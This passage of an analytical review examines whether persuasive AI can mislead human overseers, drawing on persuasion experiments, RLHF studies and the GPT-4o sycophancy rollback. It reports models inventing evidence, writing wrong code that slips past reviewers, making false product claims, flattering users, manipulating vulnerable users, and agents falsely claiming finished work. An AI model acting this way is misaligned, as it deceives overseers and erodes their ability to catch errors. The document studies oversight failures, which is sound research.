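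Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Such familiarity should help a human colleague who disagrees with an AI system's recommendation, but an overseer who has used an assistant every day for a year may have come to know and trust it too.

The chat format also handicapped the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A human expert who spends a week on a 20-page memo gives the reader as much text as an AI does. The AI's lead should therefore be larger when an overseer asks questions and gets a full answer within a second than when the overseer reads a finished document.

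The best evidence from outside surveys comes from an eight-week experiment. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, it argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

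Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli goes further, arguing that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world at all. Kalla's open conversation had a large effect, however, so neither conclusion implies a ceiling on persuasive ability. The stealth result depends on both how persuasive the chatbot was and how often its subject came up, and an economic policy may seldom come up in daily life.

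An overseer's situation is more like the single conversation, because the subject is always the work under review. Still, Kalla's result counts against one version of the worry, in which a system gradually shifts its users' opinions through many small remarks. It is weaker evidence about deference to a trusted assistant, because the chatbot argued against views people already held.

### What a true ceiling would look like

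Persuasion could be limited by the persuader or by the listener. One obvious limit on listeners is reading speed. At about 240 words a minute, a person could read some 3,400 words in a 14-minute conversation, even if they wrote nothing back. Six AI replies of 294 words total about 1,800 words, which already takes more than half of that time to read, so the AI could at most roughly double its output. If persuasive impact kept rising by 2.6 points for each doubling of claims, that would add only two or three points. Longer conversations or better arguments would raise the limit.

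Listeners' opinions also limit what an experiment can detect. In the expert comparison, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement and 3.7 among those who began fairly high. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10, however good the argument is. Settled opinions have a similar effect. Vanguard reports that the US election experiment moved Donald Trump's supporters toward Kamala Harris by almost 4 points, while the same approach moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10. A series of experiments on much-debated subjects could therefore show no increase in AI persuasion because listeners already agreed or had made up their minds, even if AI had become more persuasive.

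Showing a real ceiling would require testing successive generations of models under one protocol, on issues where people's views can still shift, with at least one old model included in every round for comparison. It would also help to test each model with and without a limit on how much it can say in a given time. If newer models were more persuasive only without the limit, the gains would come from saying more in the same time. Gains under the limit would mean that the arguments had improved, and the claim that AI argues only about as well as a champion debater would be out of date.

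The models would also need to try different strategies. All of the AI persuaders in the expert comparison's opinion experiments used the same fact-first approach, so a flat result might show only that this approach had reached its limit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the conversations that combined the most effective methods moved opinions by 15.9 points, which hints that larger shifts than 12.9 points are possible, though the two studies covered different issues.

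Finally, such experiments would have to be large or run for a long time. With about 1,000 conversations per human group, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate differences to within about 1.5 points. By the rough calculation from two models and one slope, growth in computing power alone would add perhaps 1.1 points a year, which is less than that margin. A year without measurable progress would therefore be almost no evidence that AI persuasion had stopped improving.

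## Whether skill at changing opinions carries over to misleading reviewers

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions on policy, which have no verifiably correct answer, while an overseer has to judge whether work is correct. An AI that shifts people's views on pensions by 12 points may or may not be able to persuade a programmer to approve a faulty program. The two situations differ in at least four ways.

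People should be harder to mislead about questions that have a right answer, because a false argument has to fit with what they already know. But most people care less about a physics puzzle than about politics, so they may give up their answer to the puzzle more easily. Expertise should help reviewers within their own field, though developers increasingly want AI to do work that few people understand. Extra time should also help, as long as reviewers can find evidence that would expose a mistake. Repeated contact could expose an unreliable system, or it could build trust in one that misleads people only occasionally.

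A few experiments can measure some of these effects because they used questions with known answers. Their participants were not specialists, so the results are more informative about time and repeated contact than about expertise.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people to take an online quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. 180 people took the quiz alone, 354 discussed each question with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could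 be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The rules banned web searches and AI tools.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly.

| Persuader | Quiz taken alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
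| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (second experiment) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude's false arguments increased the share of wrong answers by about half, from 29.8% to 44.9%, while paid humans increased it by about a quarter. So the ability to persuade carries over to questions with right answers, at least for people who cannot look anything up. A narrow majority of quiz takers still chose correctly when Claude argued for the wrong answer.

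Claude was also better than people at arguing for the truth, so its overall effect depends on how often it is right. If the effects in the table held for any mix of true and false arguments, a persuader like Claude would improve people's accuracy when it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. Current assistants easily exceed that on most questions. For an overseer, though, the important cases are those where the AI is wrong, and in those cases Claude lowered people's accuracy more than human persuaders did.

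Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). DeepSeek had a significant advantage only for wrong answers. These results do not necessarily mean AI is especially good at lying, because people who already get 70% of the questions right have less room to improve than to get worse, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The DeepSeek comparison is also weaker because it uses human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

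The AI models' advantage over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. Claude's lead started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth question. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and had disappeared by the end. The human persuaders' effectiveness stayed constant throughout.

Nearly all of this decline came from the false arguments. With each question, quiz takers became 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude toward a wrong answer, while the decline for right answers was small enough to be due to chance. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterward (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

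This is encouraging for oversight, because people became more resistant to falsehoods without rejecting good advice. But Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time, to people who knew most of the answers. A system that is wrong once in a hundred times, on subjects its overseer doesn't know, gives the overseer far fewer chances to learn to tell its false claims from its good advice.

### Why confident wording is a poor warning sign

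Reviewers could protect themselves more easily if misleading AI arguments had a recognizable style. One candidate is the use of words that express extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more of these words than human persuaders did, and that conversations with more of them were more persuasive. In a statistical model with five features of the text, only this one accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage.

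The result has not held up well. DeepSeek used these words more often than Claude but was less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that the AI used fewer of them than people did in the experiments with canvassers and champion debaters, and that adjusting for confident and cautious wording did not reduce the AI's lead. A reviewer looking for overconfident phrasing would therefore miss much of what makes these systems persuasive.

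### Whether people notice false claims

Listeners' suspicions are also a poor guide to a persuader's accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* checked persuaders' factual claims with an automated web search. The correlation between a persuader's inaccuracy and listeners' sense of being lied to was only 0.05, which means that one explains a quarter of one percent of the variation in the other.

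Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with both persuasion and listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive impact, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

These are correlations, and an overseer who expects mistakes and can look up a claim should do better. But the result does mean that we can't rely on false claims feeling wrong to readers. The researchers conclude that if audiences cannot filter out inaccurate claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the AI. Relying on those people helps little when they are also the overseers.

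Research on conspiracy theories has found similar results. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory with one that argued against it. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as better (4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84) and said those arguments gave them more new information. Both AIs increased people's trust in generative AI, but the one arguing for the conspiracy increased it slightly more (by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37).

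The researchers suggest that false stories may seem more informative because they are surprising. Participants had also chosen theories they found partly believable, so only the AI that promoted the theory was agreeing with them. An overseer who hopes a piece of work is finished is in a similar position when an AI system reports that it is.

When AI argues for the truth, it seems to persuade mainly through evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several explanations of why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The only change that substantially weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. People therefore respond to evidence, as an overseer should, but they also respond to invented or selective evidence if they cannot check it.

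People may be less inclined to test an argument by objecting to it when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many saw little point in trying to change an AI's position because they thought it was fixed.

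Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. Tomaino's explanation may also matter less in a review, because a reviewer can reject the work without changing the AI's mind. It matters more if the reviewer relies on questioning the system to find its mistakes, because a reviewer who sees no point in objecting may never get the weak reply that would have revealed the error.

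### How a good record changes what people accept

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people interact with the same AI several times. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and got about half right, roughly the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

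The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers also varied whether people learned the correct answer after each conversation. The most demanding version, with 420 participants, used a final question that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. About half the participants held conversations. The table shows how many of them gave up their correct answer.

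| The AI's record in the first four conversations | People who learned the correct answers | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

Feedback helped people a great deal against an AI that was always wrong. Without feedback, they did not learn to distrust it, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the final question was one people had little confidence in answering. Without feedback, the AI persuaded them about 90% of the time, whether it had been right or wrong before.

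The same feedback seems to have made people more vulnerable to an AI that had been right four times. Two thirds of those who received it abandoned a correct answer they had been almost sure of, compared with 38% of those who never learned that the AI had been right. The planned tests did not include this comparison, but with around 50 people in each group, a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

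This is a small version of the danger that an assistant gives good advice until one important decision, then gives bad advice. An overseer who checks a system's routine work learns how reliable it is on that work. If every check goes well, the overseer will reasonably trust the system more, which makes a rare false answer harder to catch. Feedback protects against a system that is generally unreliable, but not against one whose errors are concentrated where nobody checks.

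The results also help explain why the AI's influence faded in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. Those quiz takers could answer 70% of the questions alone, so they had many chances to notice a false argument. The participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues knew much less. When they were very confident at the start, they sometimes resisted false arguments better than true ones, even without feedback. But on the questions they were least sure about, the AI was equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

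Another experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. People always received feedback, and the adviser was equally likely to be right on the final question. GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time if its earlier advice had all been right and 55% if half of it had been wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A good record therefore made GPT-5 more persuasive by a larger margin than it did human advisers. The human advisers were other participants who often knew no more about the question than the people they advised, which may explain why a few correct answers did not earn them much trust.

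People were more likely to abandon a confident, correct answer when they could discuss the question with the AI (42%) than when it announced its answer without giving reasons (17%). Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. Where overseers can check an answer independently, they might therefore be safer doing so without asking the system to explain itself.

People were also poor at recognizing why an AI was wrong. After an AI had misled them on purpose, they thought it was about as likely to have made an honest error as to have been instructed to deceive them. An overseer might ask for a correction after an honest error, but should distrust all the related work after a deception.

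The AI in these experiments was instructed to persuade, and the conversations were short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment. Participants were warned that the adviser might be wrong, but they faced no penalty for mistakes and could not consult other sources.

### When research increases confidence in wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people more of the advantages that real reviewers have. They paid 106 British freelancers to judge answers to 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation to or from Lojban, an invented language. The answers came from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which got 36 right and 12 wrong.

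For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer with its explanation, and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer.

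Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right from wrong. But after about 16 hours of research each, they were correct on 73% to 74% of the questions, which was no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

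The lists of points to investigate did not help overall, and they slightly lowered accuracy in the first wave of participants. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions were likely to lead a non-specialist toward the right answer. Some participants researched several suggestions without getting any closer to the error.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and therefore trusted it more. That can be sound reasoning, but how much more they should trust it depends on how likely the research was to expose a mistake. Suppose that GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, that research exposes a wrong answer with probability d, and that it never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds no problem, the probability that the answer is right is

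0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − d))

Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident that an answer is right, then searches for errors and finds none. If the search would expose 80% of wrong answers, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 94%. If it would expose only 20%, confidence should rise to 79%. A non-specialist who spends 20 minutes checking a point of surgery is probably closer to the second case, but may believe the search was more thorough than it was.

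Good research should reduce confidence in wrong answers on average, because the drops when it exposes an error should outweigh the small increases when it doesn't. In this study, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which is why Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. However, there were only 12 wrong answers, and a few questions with misleading evidence online could have influenced the average.

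Nobody had instructed GPT-4 to deceive in this experiment. It gave its usual answer with an explanation, and people found their own reasons to believe it. The result supports the argument that overseers may approve convincing errors even if no system is trying to mislead them. It also makes giving reviewers more time less reassuring, because extra time helped little without the relevant knowledge. Specialists in law or surgery would presumably have done better.

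### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Some earlier research seemed to show that people could oversee AI well just by talking to it. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the model alone or people without it. Participants reported strategies such as cross-examining the model, which suggested that they had learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

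Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who got a question right had sent the model fewer messages (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6 when they got it wrong), and they did best on questions where they sent none. They may have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't. But people probably also ask more about harder questions, which could explain the pattern too. The pattern did not appear in a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read, where they could seldom have known the answer without the model.

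The strategy can make a team more accurate than either member even though the person never evaluates the model's reasoning. If the overseer knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability m on any question, the team's accuracy is

k + (1 − k) × m

The overseer corrects every error within the share k and accepts every error outside it. If the model's errors are spread evenly, the false approval rate is 1 − k. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that an overseer working alone guesses between two options when they do not know the answer.

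| Answers the overseer knows | Model's accuracy | Overseer alone | Both together | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 70% | 76% | 60% |
| 25% | 80% | 62.5% | 85% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 55% | 91% | 90% |

In the first row, the person adds 16 points to the model's accuracy. In the last row, the model is better and the questions are harder, so the person adds only 1 point and accepts nine out of ten errors. The team's accuracy still rises from row to row, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not see that the person's contribution to oversight had almost disappeared.

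The real decline could be steeper than the table shows, because a better model tends to make fewer mistakes its overseer can recognize. If all its remaining errors concern things the overseer does not know, the false approval rate is 100%. A system trying to mislead people would have a reason to choose cases where the overseer lacks the knowledge to catch it.

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions to answer with the help of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who could question it freely were right only 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The participants knew too little to correct the model and sometimes overruled it when it was right.

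Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new oversight method with simply deferring to the model, since a method can look successful without helping anyone detect errors. They also recommend testing whether the benefit persists as the questions get harder and the model gets better.

### Professionals who approve agents' work

The people in these experiments were students, freelancers and online participants. Software developers are the largest group of professionals who now review AI work every day, and recent research on them is mostly surveys. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily.

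Expertise does not seem to make reviewing code easy. Of these developers, 51% said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes. Only 2% generally found reviewing AI-written code unchallenging. More than two thirds agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with the amount that agents produce. In addition, 41% said they frequently encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

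Many developers who read code carefully did not take the same care with the actions their agents asked permission to take, such as running commands or opening sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review.

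Knowing about the dangers did not help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, to account for the possibility that heavier users are more likely both to hear of problems and to approve actions quickly. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful with several kinds of risky action. Wu and colleagues suggest that inspecting the changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

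These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey did not measure how many bad actions or faulty changes the developers let through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of software practitioners, found that how closely they supervised agents depended on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. It warns that software should not treat repeated approvals of the same kind of request as a preference, because the user may be tired.

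Like Anthropic's test of permission prompts, both studies are about attention more than persuasion. Persuasion matters when a developer stops to ask why an action is necessary. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed a software maintainer, who refused. One case is not enough to estimate how often such pressure succeeds. Measuring that would require giving professionals a mix of sound and faulty requests, with the agent arguing for some and staying silent on the others.

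## Whether training on human approval makes models convincing rather than correct

In most persuasion experiments, researchers instruct the AI to persuade. Ordinary training on human approval includes no such instruction, but models might still learn to mislead people if convincing errors earn the same reward as correct work. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this, using two tasks with known answers.

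In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage from the QuALITY data set, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python solution to a problem from APPS, a collection of coding exercises. The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained each model to imitate good answers, then applied RLHF and compared the versions from before and after that step.

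RLHF needs an automatic stand-in for human approval, and the study tested three. Two were reward models for the reading task. One learned from 8,525 human judgments of arguments about reading-comprehension questions, and the other from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose the better of two chatbot replies. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the third stand-in was a rule that imitated reviewers' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This crude rule matched human verdicts almost as well as reviewers matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

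People then reviewed outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts.

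### Approval before and after RLHF

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted (false approvals) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. The paper's abstract reports these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%. Reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

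The share of approved outputs that are wrong depends on the false approval rate f, the share of outputs that are correct, c, and the share of correct outputs that reviewers approve, t:

(1 − c) × f / [(1 − c) × f + c × t]

The models were right about 50% of the time on reading and 35% on programming. The reported error rates imply that reviewers approved between half and three quarters of the correct outputs. If we assume they approved 65% in every case, the share of approved outputs that are wrong rises after training from 39% to 50% for reading with the task-specific reward, from 42% to 52% for reading with the general reward, and from 46% to 58% for programming. These estimates are rough, partly because Wen and colleagues measured the approval rate for wrong outputs only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

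In the first case, half of all answers are wrong after RLHF, and so are half of the approved ones, so approved answers are no longer more likely to be correct than rejected ones. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same rise in false approvals would increase the share of approved answers that are wrong only from 7% to 10%.

### How wrong outputs got past the reviewers

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 3,700 words. At an ordinary reading speed, reviewers could read only a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

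Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and in some arguments the model started by defending one answer and finished by supporting the other. After RLHF, the model stayed with one answer, selected or invented evidence that seemed to fit, and made subtler reasoning errors. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because made-up statistics appeared to support it.

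Wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote before RLHF, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the reviewer's first test, while the one written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set and got past the reviewer. Programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to depend more on their tests. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

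The reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, which means the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and the full sets of tests. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. The problem therefore seems to come from a reward that models could get with wrong outputs, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

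Such errors may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. A detector that examines this activity had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

### The dispute over the training setup

The main published criticism is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference. They examined the training code and found that it cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all.

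If a model cannot find the right answer and its grader cannot recognize it, the model can earn more reward only by sounding better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and then justify that choice.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. To do this they had to switch to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and they also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again, the new model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

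This is a serious challenge to the reading result, but it covers only one of the three setups and involved no human reviewers. It shows that RLHF can make a model more accurate if the model and its grader both have the information they need, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even if false approvals had risen exactly as in the original experiment, the higher accuracy would have reduced the share of approved answers that are wrong from about 43% to 30% (again with t at 65%). Overseers would be better off on average, but worse at catching the remaining errors.

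The criticism applies less to the programming result. But the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task with those faults fixed.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately included the reward models' flaws in the design. They argued that a person with a few minutes cannot check a long text either, and that truncation is common in widely used training software. They said they had never told a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also cited earlier research in which human judges could not see the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice without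 mentioning these restrictions.

The defense is more convincing for the grader than for the model. Raters who cannot read the whole source are common, but no developer would deliberately hide most of a text from a model that has to answer questions about it. The reading result is therefore evidence about what happens when both the model and its grader are badly informed, and its effect sizes probably do not apply to competent training.

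The experiment has other limits, some of which Wen and colleagues acknowledge. They tested two kinds of task, asked only for verdicts of right or wrong, and did not vary the skill of the reviewers. Reviewers had three to ten minutes, which is short for work that matters. They were not professionals in the field, but they were better than an anonymous crowd. The researchers had dropped 10 of 45 freelancers and 10 of 20 students after a trial, including people who simply agreed with the model. The models were also small. A larger model can more easily earn reward by being right, but its errors may also be harder to spot.

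No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment, with human reviewers, on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether RLHF raises false approvals in current models.

### When the model knows more than the rater

Two papers from another group studied models that had relevant facts their raters lacked. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbots could see a table of product features, but the shoppers had to ask about them. During training, a language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings. One chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the simulated shopper learned how the purchase turned out.

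The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two versions, both based on Llama-3-8B, and rate it from 1 to 5.

| Training feedback | Rating right after the conversation | Rating once the outcome was known | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase met the shopper's needs.

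A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often such a chatbot claimed that a product had a feature the shopper wanted. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B made the false claim 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterward. When its information didn't mention the feature, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterward. The probabilities the model assigned to possible answers suggested that it could still largely tell what was true, but its claims no longer reflected this.

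This answers part of the objection to the reading experiment. These chatbots often had the right answer and still gave the wrong one, so a lack of information did not force them to bluff. But the setting strongly favors false claims, because the simulated shopper could not check anything before giving the rating and a yes was always more pleasing than a no. The models were again small, and the training feedback came from an AI.

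The effect of RLHF seems to depend mostly on what the rater can see. RLHF improved accuracy when the reward model could read the passage, but it led a chatbot that had the facts to make false claims when the rater had to rely entirely on what the chatbot said. Oversight of real work falls between these cases, and gets closer to the second as the work becomes harder to check.

Waiting for results before giving feedback helps if the results arrive soon or a model can simulate them independently of what the chatbot told the user. This works for a purchase or a restaurant recommendation. For a ten-year plan or a claim that a future model will be safe, a simulated outcome is itself a judgment that someone has to trust.

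A model that misleads only some of its raters would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found in simulations that even if only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who sampled 50 of these conversations at random would expect to see only one with a vulnerable user.

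### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Carroll also worked on the critique of the reading experiment. He and his coauthors accept that training on feedback can reward models for misleading people. They distinguish paid annotators, who work under instructions, from ordinary users, and say that training on users' feedback has already caused this problem in a real product.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

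OpenAI blames the ratings only in part. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings, which can favor agreeable replies, probably amplified the shift, and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made it worse in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement issued a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these causes.

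OpenAI again relied too heavily on approval when it decided whether to release the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction, which it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although its written principles already discouraged flattery.

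The case shows that a model can win approval, both in training and in a trial before release, without doing better work. It happened at a leading developer, in a product that millions of people used, so it can't be dismissed as the result of small models or faulty research code.

OpenAI's release of a flattering model is weaker evidence that models learn to convince reviewers that false work is right, because a flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up without changing what the user believes. A code reviewer has to judge whether the code is correct, and praise doesn't help with that. Reviewers also won't report an error they have been convinced is correct, whereas flattery is easy to see once people look for it. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release.

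The two can still overlap, since a reply that endorses a user's mistaken theory both flatters the user and strengthens a false belief.

### Whether automatic checks and AI graders solve the problem

Developers can reply that automatic checks, AI graders and written principles let them rely less on human approval than the experimenters assumed. How much these methods help depends on the kind of work.

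| Work | Usual check | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | A program compares the answers | A program |
| Code with tests | A program runs the tests | A program, plus a person for whatever the tests miss |
| Scientific or legal explanation | An AI grader applies a rubric | A learned judgment |
| Advice, tone and helpfulness | Reward models, AI graders and user ratings | Learned and human judgment |
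| Release of a new model | Evaluations, expert testing and user trials | People |

The reply is strongest for the first two rows, where a program decides. But Wen and colleagues also used an automatic check as their programming reward. It ran only two simple tests, which were too few, and the trained model's programs fooled people who wrote similar tests. The full set of tests gave much better results. So automatic checks protect against convincing errors only as far as they are thorough, and thorough tests are hardest to write for large, open-ended projects.

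Somebody or something has to decide whether an output complies with a written principle. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had the right principle but did not measure whether the model followed it. The company has since promised to treat violations as a reason to block a release. *AutoRule* (2025) proposes extracting written rules from a model's reasoning and using them as part of the reward. It cites research in which training a model simply to write longer answers worked about as well as using a learned reward model, which suggests that some reward models had learned little more than a preference for length.

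AI graders have an advantage over hurried people because they don't tire and can read a whole passage in seconds, which is how the repaired reading experiment got its better result. They also agree with people fairly often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the combined verdict of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human labels on 92% of the examples checked.

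But an AI grader's agreement with people is reassuring only if the people are right, and it can vary within a single task. *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts review 50 AI-written court judgments. Their scores correlated well with an AI grader's for verdict consistency (0.77) but much less for factual consistency (0.45). Factual errors are also the ones readers are most likely to miss in a convincing judgment.

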